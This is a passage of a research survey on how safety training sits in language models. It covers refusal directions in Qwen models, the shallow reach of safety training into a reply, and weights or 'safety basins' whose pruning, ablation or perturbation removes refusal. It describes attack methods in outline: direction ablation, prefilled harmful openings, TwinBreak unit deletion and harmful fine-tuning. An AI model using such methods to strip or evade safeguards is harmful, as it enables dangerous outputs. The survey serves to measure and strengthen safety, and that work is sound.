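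The 14B result is also hard to interpret because the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell after ablation, and Winninger cannot explain why. An answer counted as harmful only if the model both agreed to help and supplied harmful information. If ablation made the 14B model less competent, some of its attempts to comply may not have counted, and the 19% would understate how much refusal was removed. Refusal in this model may still rest on more directions, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests.

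The count also depends on how the directions are extracted. Winninger tried the cone method of Wollschläger and colleagues on the 8B model, as well as a method that finds a separate direction for each topic of harmful request. With three directions, these produced harmful answers to 28% and 22% of requests respectively, compared with 62% for Winninger's own method. Neither reached 40% even with five directions. Depending on the method chosen, a study of this model could therefore report that refusal needs three directions or more than five.

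Most of the extra directions also failed to induce refusal when added. When Winninger added the top direction to the 8B model's activations, the model refused harmless requests, as expected. Adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and adding the next two had no clear effect. If a refusal direction must both reduce refusal when removed and induce it when added, the 8B model has one and perhaps two. Winninger leaves open whether these results reflect an implementation error or a misunderstanding of how the model represents refusal.

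All these figures depend on judging whether a model refused, which Winninger regards as the study's main weakness. Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, so searching for stock phrases at the start of the reply does not work. The study used two language models as judges, which agreed 84% of the time. Some replies are hard for anyone to classify, such as one that agrees to explain how to build a bomb but lists soap as the main ingredient.

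### Size or training

The comparison between the two Qwen generations is probably the most informative part of the study. Removing one direction led Qwen 2.5 7B to give harmful answers to 77% of requests, compared with 20% for Qwen 3 8B. The plain difference-in-means method shows a similar gap, 65% against 7%. The billion-parameter difference in size is unlikely to explain this. The developers trained the two models differently, and Qwen 3 reasons before it answers, which may give it more opportunities to return to a refusal.

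The first generation of Qwen supports the same conclusion, since removing one direction had about as strong an effect at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. Size may still play some part, because within Qwen 3 the effect of removing a single direction falls steadily from 73% in the smallest model to 6% in the largest. But that trend rests on four models from one family, and random ablation also disrupted the smallest model.

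Comparisons of individual models at different stages of training suggest that the refusal direction comes mostly from safety training, not from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Reblitz-Richardson used checkpoints of OLMo 3 to compare the refusal direction in the finished model with its nearest equivalent in the base model. The cosine similarity was only 0.155, where the 95th percentile for chance was 0.070, and it did not rise over the later part of pretraining. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, had settled by the end of pretraining. Labunets found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B. The base version seldom refused, and ablating its candidate direction had a negligible effect. A working refusal direction was present after the first round of fine-tuning on example conversations, although ablating it had less effect then than at later stages.

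### How repeated openings concentrate the training signal

If refusal comes largely from this later training, the details of the training data may determine how many directions carry it. Labunets examined one such detail, the first token of each refusal. In many datasets that token is "I", which begins a stock apology or "I can't help with that".

During this training, the model sees a harmful request and predicts the first token of the reply. If the prediction is wrong, the training signal pushes the last-layer activation towards the vector for the correct token and away from the vectors for the tokens the model was predicting. When every refusal in the data begins with "I", every push includes the vector for "I", so the activations for quite different harmful requests move along nearly the same line. The pushes point in more varied directions when refusals begin in many ways.

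Stable rank measures how widely the rows of a table of numbers are spread across different directions. It is the sum of all the squared entries divided by the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. If every row lies along one line through the origin, the two sums are equal and the stable rank is 1.

To apply this to the openings of refusals, write one row for each of the N refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. Each row contributes 1 to the sum of squares, so the total is N. Now choose any direction of length 1, with an entry u for each token. The reading of a row along it is simply the entry for that row's opening token, so the sum of squared readings is

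c₁u₁² + c₂u₂² + c₃u₃² + …

where c₁ is the number of refusals that open with the first token, c₂ the number that open with the second, and so on. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so this sum is a weighted average of the counts. It can never exceed the largest count, and it reaches that value when the direction points entirely along the most common opening. Therefore

stable rank = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest share)

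If 80 of 100 refusals share an opening, the stable rank is 100 / 80 = 1.25, even if the other 20 all open differently. If the 100 refusals divide evenly among five openings, the stable rank is 100 / 20 = 5. A few unusual refusals in an otherwise uniform dataset therefore barely change the stable rank, because it depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening.

This result is exact for the target tokens but looser for the activations, which determine the count. The model's own predictions and its later layers both alter the signal as it passes back through the network. When Labunets gave a fixed set of 80 harmful requests up to 16 different openings, the stable rank of the training signal at layer 7 of the 16-layer model ranged from half to nearly twice that of the targets. It rose overall as the openings became more varied. The activations behind the model's actual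 refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 at the layers that Labunets examined most closely, which fits the common finding that one direction accounts for most refusal behavior.

In the most direct test, Labunets taught versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse the same 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. Labunets stopped training each version at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the time, to compare the versions at similar refusal rates. The versions with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed less of their refusal. The questions were harmless, so none of these versions had learned anything about values. Labunets did not test whether ablating several directions would undo the added robustness.

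### What the count tracks

The number of refusal directions found in a model mostly reflects how developers trained it to refuse and how researchers searched for the directions. A stricter threshold or a different search method can change the count by several directions in the same model. Dividing the count by the model's width would correct for the extra dimensions in larger models, but not for these other influences. Refusal also relies heavily on a reply's first tokens, which is a separate sign of shallow training, so a low count and a short response depth may have the same cause.

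The count measures how easily someone with access to a model's weights could delete its refusals, so developers who publish their weights have good reason to want it to rise. Testing the thesis requires comparing the number of directions that carry refusal with the number that carry a skill such as arithmetic, using the same method in the same models. Neither Qwen study made this comparison.

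## Measuring how far into a response safety training reaches

Response depth is how many tokens into a reply safety training still changes a model's predictions. Researchers measure it by comparing a safety-trained model's predictions with its base model's at each token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) established the usual method and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens. Later studies have found ways to extend the difference to later tokens, but have also shown that many things besides safety can affect the measurement.

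### The divergence curve

At each position in a reply, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. It grows when the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

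Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply to a request for bomb-making instructions: "I", which opens a refusal, and "Step", which opens the instructions. The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model might split its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens where the base model splits it evenly, giving a divergence of only 0.02. A plot of these values by position starts high and soon drops almost to zero, a pattern researchers call shallow.

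Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position, both models read the instruction and the harmful answer up to that point. The curve therefore shows how much safety training still affects a reply that is already harmful. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

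The models' behaviour fitted the curve. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 produced harmful content in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions when no opening was supplied, but to only 2% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model can evidently already continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by getting the model to start one.

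Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the first Gemma from early 2024, but *Any-Depth Alignment* found a similar weakness in the behaviour of models from 2025. When a response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusals fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several model families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Refusals fell more slowly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Outsiders can measure refusal rates without the base model, which the divergence curve requires.

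### Why ordinary training stops early

Qi and colleagues attribute the limited reach of safety training to the training data. People who write example conversations don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

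Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes this argument mathematically. Let h be the expected harm of the finished reply, given the tokens so far. Young proves that the training signal at a position depends on how h varies with the choice of the next token. Suppose replies that open with "I" are always harmless and replies that open with "Step" are always harmful. The first token then determines whether h is 0 or 1, so the signal there is strong. After "Step", h is 1 whatever comes next, so training teaches the model nothing about later positions. Young calls the point by which the harm is settled the **harm horizon**.

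The theorem is exact, but in practice the first few words seldom determine completely whether a response is harmful, because the model can stop halfway. Young's estimate of the resulting divergence also treats each position as having its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about the first token may also affect later ones.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by studying base models. They gave the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful instructions, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each token. In both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. When such a model is safety-trained on a complete refusal, it can already predict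 much of the later text and has less to learn from it.

Neither explanation involves capability or values. Both predict a shallow curve for any model trained in the standard way, so a shallow curve in a new model could mean only that its developer kept the usual training objective.

### What else moves the curve

The divergence also doesn't show whether safety training made the later model safer. It rises whenever the two models' predictions differ, even if only the formatting has changed. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined the tokens to which the base model still gave a higher probability than the aligned model did, and most of the frequent ones were punctuation and formatting. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), the divergence between the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 18.9 on adversarial prompts and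 23.4 on benign ones. A large divergence on harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety unless researchers also report the divergence on harmless ones.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, includes that control. Divergence stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and very low on a general dataset, as expected if training has changed safe behaviour and little else. Another control accounts for tokens that may have high divergence wherever they occur. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes each token's average divergence and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token appears, which leaves the part due to the token rather than its position.

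The choice of reference model can change the shape of the divergence curve. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it commits to a decision. It diverges most from an unaligned counterpart around the token that records the decision, and the difference then fades. Both the aligned and unaligned versions differ sharply from the base model starting at the first token, and they stay different, because the base model starts answering at once. A researcher who used only the base model as a reference could mistake this change of format for deep safety training.

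### Training that reaches further

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the safety training of Llama 2 7B reach further into its responses. They wrote 256 **safety recovery examples**, in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Half the time the harmful part was omitted, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. After this training, the divergence over later tokens was much higher. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written, the model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

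The improvement weakens further into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training on responses that began with 500 tokens of harmful text. This version refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

Young's analysis suggests why the effect might fade. It adds a penalty to training for failing to turn back after a harmful beginning. Beyond the harm horizon, the best achievable probability of turning back is

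σ(logit(p) + μ × γ^(t − 1))

where p is the base model's probability of producing a word such as "Sorry" at position t, μ is the strength of the penalty, and γ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks with depth. The logit converts a probability to log-odds and σ converts it back. If p is 1% and μ is 5, the probability near the start of the reply rises to about 60%. With γ at 0.99, it is only about 6% at position 101. Setting γ to 1 would remove the decline, but the model would then have to depart from its base version over the whole length of the reply, at some risk to its other abilities.

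*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gets further without recovery examples, by presenting pairs of safe and unsafe replies in stages from easy to hard. It measures suppression, a simpler quantity than divergence:

δ(t) = ln(base probability of the unsafe token at t) − ln(trained probability of the same token)

Suppression is positive when training has made the unsafe token less likely and negative when training has made it more likely. Summed over the first 128 tokens, it was about three times as large after staged training as after standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, it averaged 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token in that range became about 27 and 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

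So even the standard method had some effect well past the opening. But the unsafe replies came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and preference training works by making such replies less likely, so the measurement partly reflects how well each method achieved its training objective. Attack results are more independent evidence. When attackers wrote the first words of the answer, attacks on Qwen 3 8B succeeded 60% of the time after standard training and 24% after staged training. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 42% and 29%.

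### What the activations show later in a reply

To trace the internal signal of harm, *Any-Depth Alignment* recorded activations every 25 tokens in harmful and harmless replies of up to 500 tokens. It took them both at the last token the model had written and at an inserted copy of the assistant header, the tokens that open the model's turn.

At the start of a reply, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Further in, they separated clearly at the inserted header but became harder to tell apart at the last written token. Simple probes on the header's activations reached more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. When the header was inserted after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time.

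One likely reason is that safety training has always taught refusal at the header, so that is where a model's assessment of harm connects to its decision to refuse or comply. The signal may also grow clearer simply because 500 tokens of weapon instructions are easier to recognize as harmful than a cleverly worded request. A clear signal at the header doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the probe worked nearly perfectly on a distilled DeepSeek model that was much less likely to refuse when given the header.

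### Refusal over long chains of thought

Reasoning models complicate the measurement because they may write thousands of tokens before the visible answer. Shallow training could affect the start of the reasoning, the start of the answer, or both.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last-layer activation and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal climbed to about the same level as in well-aligned models, held steady, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the template that closes the reasoning. Phi-4 and the thinking version of Qwen 3 showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.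 Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, took a behavioural approach. They cut a chain of thought after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times, and checked how much the outcomes still varied. They used 32 prompts for which the chain of thought largely determined the outcome. In a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. When asked about identity theft, the model almost always complied if its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might commit it, and always refused if its reasoning began by saying that someone was asking how to commit it. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

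These findings are hard to reconcile because both studies used the distilled Llama model. If the first sentence of the model's reasoning has already settled that it will comply, a high refusal score through the rest of the reasoning can't represent a decision to refuse. The probe may instead be detecting recognition of harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. It was also trained only on activations from the final position of each sequence, so it may not measure refusal at earlier positions. But the two studies used different prompts, so the drop may still be a real loss of refusal on requests where the first sentence doesn't settle whether the model will comply.

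A divergence curve needs to separate the reasoning from the answer, because averaging over the whole output would hide a collapse that spans only a few tokens between them.

### Measuring depth across sizes and generations

No published study seems to have measured how far into a response safety training reaches across several sizes or generations of one model family under a fixed training recipe. *A2D* (2025) comes closest. It compares two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in the blanks in a text over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. In both versions, the divergence from the base model was high in the earliest steps and faded quickly, but two versions of an unusual design are too few to establish a trend.

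*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but only on how often they gave harmful answers. With standard preference training, larger models were markedly less safe. With staged training, safety stayed roughly constant across sizes, with 2% to 8% harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts. The first result fits the thesis, and the second suggests that better training can prevent the decline, but both come from only three model sizes and a single training run per size.

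A proper test would start from one family with base models in at least five sizes and give each the same safety data and recipe, since *aiXamine* attributes a model's safety profile mainly to training after the base stage. The researchers would then run these steps:

- Have one outside model write the harmful answers, so that every size reads the same text.
- Compute the divergence curve for each size and subtract the curve for harmless answers.
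- Record the position by which half of the remaining divergence has accumulated.
- Repeat all this for a skill, using training that teaches the models to solve a type of problem and test answers that begin with a mistake.

The last step supplies the capability reading against which to judge any trend in the safety curves.

Comparing generations of models is harder because developers change their training recipes between releases and many never publish the base model. Newer base models may also have been trained on transcripts of earlier chatbots refusing requests. Such a base model would refuse more often, so its divergence from the finished model would shrink even if the finished model's safe behaviour reached just as deep. Researchers would therefore need to report, alongside the divergence curve, how often each model recovers from a harmful beginning.

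### Depth in tokens and depth of values

A short response depth is reasonable evidence about how a model behaves when someone else writes the opening words of its response. A person who cared about preventing harm would stop writing bomb instructions once they noticed what they were doing, so a model that continues after five words of someone else's text doesn't seem to be acting on that concern. However, continuing a document that already contains instructions is also what the base model learned to do. Response depth is weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it writes its own opening words, so a short depth doesn't by itself show that the model's values are superficial.

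A long response depth is no easier to interpret. Qi and colleagues use recovery examples in which a harmful answer, such as the first step in making a bomb, breaks off into an apology. They acknowledge that the resulting text is not coherent. A model can learn from 256 of these examples that harmful passages tend to end in refusals without gaining any new reason to avoid harm. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines depth as the position at which a reply enters a refusal and after which it should never return to harmful content. This definition requires more than a high divergence, but it still concerns only whether the model keeps refusing. Lyu and colleagues also doubt that depth is the basic quantity, and prefer to train models to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it begins.

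Young's harm horizon suggests a test closer to the thesis. Most of these measurements use requests that are plainly harmful from the start, which a model can refuse in one sentence. In a long task, such as administering a company's servers, the first harmful choice may come only after hundreds of harmless ones, and training on such tasks would provide a training signal at those later positions. If a model trained only on plainly harmful requests still made the right choice late in a long task, its safe behaviour would have generalized beyond the opening tokens that its training mostly changed.

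## Measuring how few weights carry safety and how far weights can move before it fails

Safety training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it computes with. Researchers can measure how much further the weights must change before the model stops refusing harmful requests. Some delete selected weights to find the safety-critical ones, the smallest share whose removal ends refusal but leaves general ability mostly intact. Others shift all the weights at random to find how far they can move before refusal fails, a distance called the width of the safety basin. Both methods measure resistance to tampering, not whether the model behaves well in new situations. Only basin width has a measured trend with model size, and larger models have wider basins for skills as well as for safety.

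### Separating safety weights from useful ones

Ranking every weight by its importance to refusals and deleting the highest-ranked ones also damages a model's other abilities, because the model needs many of the same weights to understand a request and write a sentence. When Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, refusals disappeared, largely because the model had stopped working. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four.

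Wei and colleagues therefore scored each weight twice, once on refusals of 420 harmful instructions and once on answers to ordinary ones:

importance = |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, which is roughly how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The researchers then took a **set difference**:

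safety-critical weights = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for usefulness)

They did this separately for each row of each weight matrix. Suppose a row has ten weights and both percentages are 30. If weights 2, 5 and 9 matter most for safety and weights 2, 5 and 7 matter most for usefulness, only weight 9 is safety-critical.

After trying many values of p and q, Wei and colleagues found that deleting less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. When an attacker also manipulated the prompt or how the model chose its words, deleting less than 1% was enough.

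The 3% figure is the limit of the search, not a measured minimum. It also depends on how much lost ability is acceptable. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 on these tests has lost about two-fifths of its margin over guessing.

Their other method, **orthogonal projection**, removes directions instead of individual weights. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. By recording a matrix's outputs during refusals, researchers can find the few directions that best reproduce them, and they can do the same for ordinary answers. They then subtract this from the matrix W:

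ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

Here Πₛ keeps the part of the output along the safety directions, and I − Πᵤ removes the part along the useful directions. Suppose a matrix produces the output (3, 4), the main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the main useful direction is (1, 0). The output lies entirely along the safety direction, with a component of 5. Removing its useful part leaves (0, 4), and subtracting that from the output gives (3, 0). The component along the useful direction is still 3, but the component along the safety direction has dropped from 5 to 1.8.

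In Llama 2 7B, each matrix has up to 4,096 such components, which Wei and colleagues call ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of them, about 2.5%, was enough to undo safety. In one setting, the model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests under normal use and more than 90% under attack, while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Removing ranks gives stronger evidence than deleting single weights that safety and ability are separable, because the model lost no measurable ability.

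### What freezing the weights protected

If safety depends on so few weights, a developer might protect it by freezing them during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They froze the weights that ranked highest for safety, then fine-tuned the model on small numbers of harmless instructions, which can accidentally weaken refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model did not refuse.

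| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped against the smallest dataset but hardly at all against the others, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the number of safety-critical weights predicts how easily someone could remove a model's safety by deleting weights, but it poorly predicts whether safety survives further training. That matters for the thesis because developers normally make models more capable by training them further and have no reason to delete their weights.

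### Attention heads

Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the 10 to 300 heads with the most accurate probes damaged safety less than deleting weights chosen by set difference, when compared at the same level of remaining ability. So a head can contain information about harm without contributing much to refusal.

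The weights that matter for safety overlapped less with those that matter for usefulness in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers. Yin and colleagues found that a small group of attention heads can still matter for safety in reasoning models. In mixture-of-experts models, the share of weights that matter for safety also depends on whether researchers count all the weights or only those used to process a given token.

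### Rebuilding safety after deleting it

Newer models have the same weakness, although the figures are not directly comparable. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses an attack called *TwinBreak* as its main test. In *TwinBreak*, a "neuron" is a whole unit in an MLP layer, not a single weight. The attack runs pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, finds the 1% of units whose outputs differ most, and sets their weights to zero. It repeats this process, normally five times.

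Dashtbani and Dmitrienko asked whether training could make safety less concentrated. They identified the safety-critical units, deleted the most important ones and fine-tuned what remained on 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses to safety prompts, along with 1,000 harmless examples. They gradually deleted the rest of the safety-critical units during training, so that the model had to refuse without them, and then restored all the deleted units.

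They then attacked the retrained models, searching again for safety-critical units. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for how specific and useful the harmful answers were. For the unit-deletion attack, each prompt's score is its highest across the rounds.

| Model | Units deleted: original model | Units deleted: retrained model | Retrained model, 15 rounds | One refusal direction removed: original | One refusal direction removed: retrained |
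|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Extra training alone does not explain the gain. In Gemma 2, the same fine-tuning lowered the score only to 0.52 with no units deleted and to 0.50 with random units deleted. General ability changed little, with MMLU exam scores shifting by −3.2 to +0.7 percentage points.

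The retrained models also better resisted the removal of a refusal direction, which the training had not targeted. The improvement was weaker against NeuroStrike, another unit-deletion attack, which still scored 0.44 on the retrained Qwen model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko inferred how widely safety was spread after retraining from the failure of the attacks, without measuring it directly. They did not test fine-tuning attacks, so the retrained models may still be vulnerable to the fine-tuning that defeated Wei's frozen weights.

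The usual training method therefore seems to be why safety is concentrated in few weights, so a developer could improve this measure without changing the model's values. The same is true of the number of refusal directions.

### The safety basin

Deleting chosen weights shows what a well-informed attacker could do. Random changes show how much room a model has around its current weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, move a model along a random direction d by an amount α:

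new weights = θ + α × d

θ stands for the original weights. The researchers first rescale the random direction in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. For example, a layer with weights (3, 4) has length 5, so a random direction of (0.8, −0.6) becomes (4, −3). Adding it at α = 0.1 changes the layer to (3.4, 3.7). The researchers vary α from −0.5 to 0.5 and give the model 80 harmful requests at each step. They record the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that contain no stock refusal phrase.

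In each of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level while the weights moved within a range around their starting values. Beyond that range, it jumped almost to 100%. On a plot, the low stretch and its steep sides look like a basin.

A refusal detector that searches for stock phrases also counts gibberish as a successful attack, and Llama 2 produces gibberish at α = ±0.5. But Peng and colleagues found the same shape with a classifier that judged whether responses were unsafe, and Llama 2 remained fluent up to about α = ±0.4.

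Llama 2's responses to two sample prompts along one line show that safety and skill can fail separately. At α = −0.25, it correctly calculated how much a start-up had spent over two years, but it also gave guidelines for creating and distributing viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but claimed that the start-up question lacked information. These are single responses, but they show why an average over several directions is more reliable than one plot, since safety failed first in one direction and arithmetic in the other.

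### Computing the VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize a basin with a number they call VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), over all sampled α where S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the attack success rate at distance α, and S_max is its highest possible value, 100. The researchers average the result over three random directions.

VISAGE measures the average depth of the safety basin, so it can rank a wide basin below a narrow one. Suppose a model's attack success rates at α = −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 are 100, 20, 0, 10 and 100. The formula leaves out the two points at 100, and the other three have margins of 80, 100 and 90, for a score of 90. A second model with rates of 20, 20, 0, 10 and 10 stays fairly safe over the entire range, but its margins of 80, 80, 100, 90 and 90 average only 88. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure.

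With a safety-focused system prompt, Llama 3 8B had a VISAGE score of 90.4. With their default prompts, Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Vicuna appears in two tables with scores of 77.4 and 73.3, a gap larger than the one between Llama 2 and Mistral. The system prompt can affect the score more than the choice of model does. An earlier version of Mistral fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when the researchers removed its default prompt. Comparing models by VISAGE therefore requires using the same prompt for all of them.

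Peng and colleagues present the score as a predictor of how badly fine-tuning will damage safety. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate rose to 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna, which has the lower score. This order fits the prediction, but both models had lost nearly all their safety, and two models are too few to establish a relationship.

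Their plots of the fine-tuning path show that each round of training on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights further from their starting point until the model left the basin. When they mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

### Do skills have basins too?

Peng and colleagues contrast this shape with the capability landscape. They tested Llama 2 on three MMLU subjects along one random direction. Its scores generally peaked near the original weights and declined gradually, though algebra had another peak at α = 0.2. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

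Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, disagree. They attribute the contrast between safety and skills to how Peng and colleagues scored skills, using the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Those probabilities shift smoothly as the weights change, whereas a model either refuses or doesn't, and either solves a maths problem or doesn't. When Chen and colleagues had models write out their answers and marked each one right or wrong, basins appeared for general knowledge, maths and coding as well as safety.

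Adding random noise to every weight of Qwen 2.5 7B did not change its safety score up to a noise level of 0.001, or its maths and general knowledge scores up to 0.0015. At 0.0015 its coding score had fallen from 0.88 to 0.86, and by 0.006 its coding ability was gone. These noise levels are absolute, while Peng's α is relative to the length of each layer, so the two can't be compared directly.

Overall, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-ability basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-ability basin. Safety was therefore not consistently more fragile than general ability.

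However, the safety test may have been easier than the skill tests because it consists of plainly harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues found that simpler tasks tend to have wider basins. A model might tolerate much less noise if it had to recognize disguised harm, or harm that emerged only late in a long task.

### What a wide basin guarantees after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also use basin width to limit how much fine-tuning can damage a model. They define a basin of width σ as one where the average score falls by no more than a small tolerance when every weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they use a width of 0.003 on the safety task, where the average score is still at least 0.9. An appendix gives 0.03, but 0.003 fits their other measurements better because the model's scores were already falling at noise levels of a few thousandths.

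If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, their bound on the average safety score is

score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D / σ)

Here p is the average score before fine-tuning, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. The guaranteed score is then Φ(0.28), or 0.61, if D is 0.003, and 0.24 if D is 0.006. Doubling the width σ doubles the distance a model can move for the same guarantee.

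The bound holds for any fine-tuning data, including harmful data, but real fine-tuning easily exceeds these distances. D is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, so tiny changes to billions of weights add up. If training changed each of seven billion weights by just 0.00001, D would be about 0.84, or 280 times σ, and the guaranteed score would be practically zero. Chen and colleagues call the bound loose. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuned model with fresh noise added, not the model a developer would normally release.

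In their experiments on a small model (127 million parameters), adding noise to the weights during pre-training widened the basin, and the model lost less ability in later fine-tuning. So basin width can predict how much ability a model retains, at least in ordinary training at small scale.

When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to change the weights, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step. Fine-tuning falls between this extreme and random noise. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction of an official update for long texts behaved much like a random one. Training on ordinary instructions that differed more from the model's earlier data led to a narrower basin. Safety collapsed along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples, while maths, coding and general knowledge survived.

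That last result looks like the gap the thesis describes, but the comparison is unfair because the harmful examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests and did not train it to do maths badly. A fair comparison would also train the model for ten steps on wrong arithmetic and measure how much of its maths ability remained.

### Changes with model size

Chen and colleagues plotted safety basins for six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The 0.5-billion-parameter model hardly had one. The basins were clear at 7 billion parameters and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion, the largest size they describe. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in their one comparison, where Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B. This trend was measured mainly in one model family, and each Qwen plot follows a single random direction.

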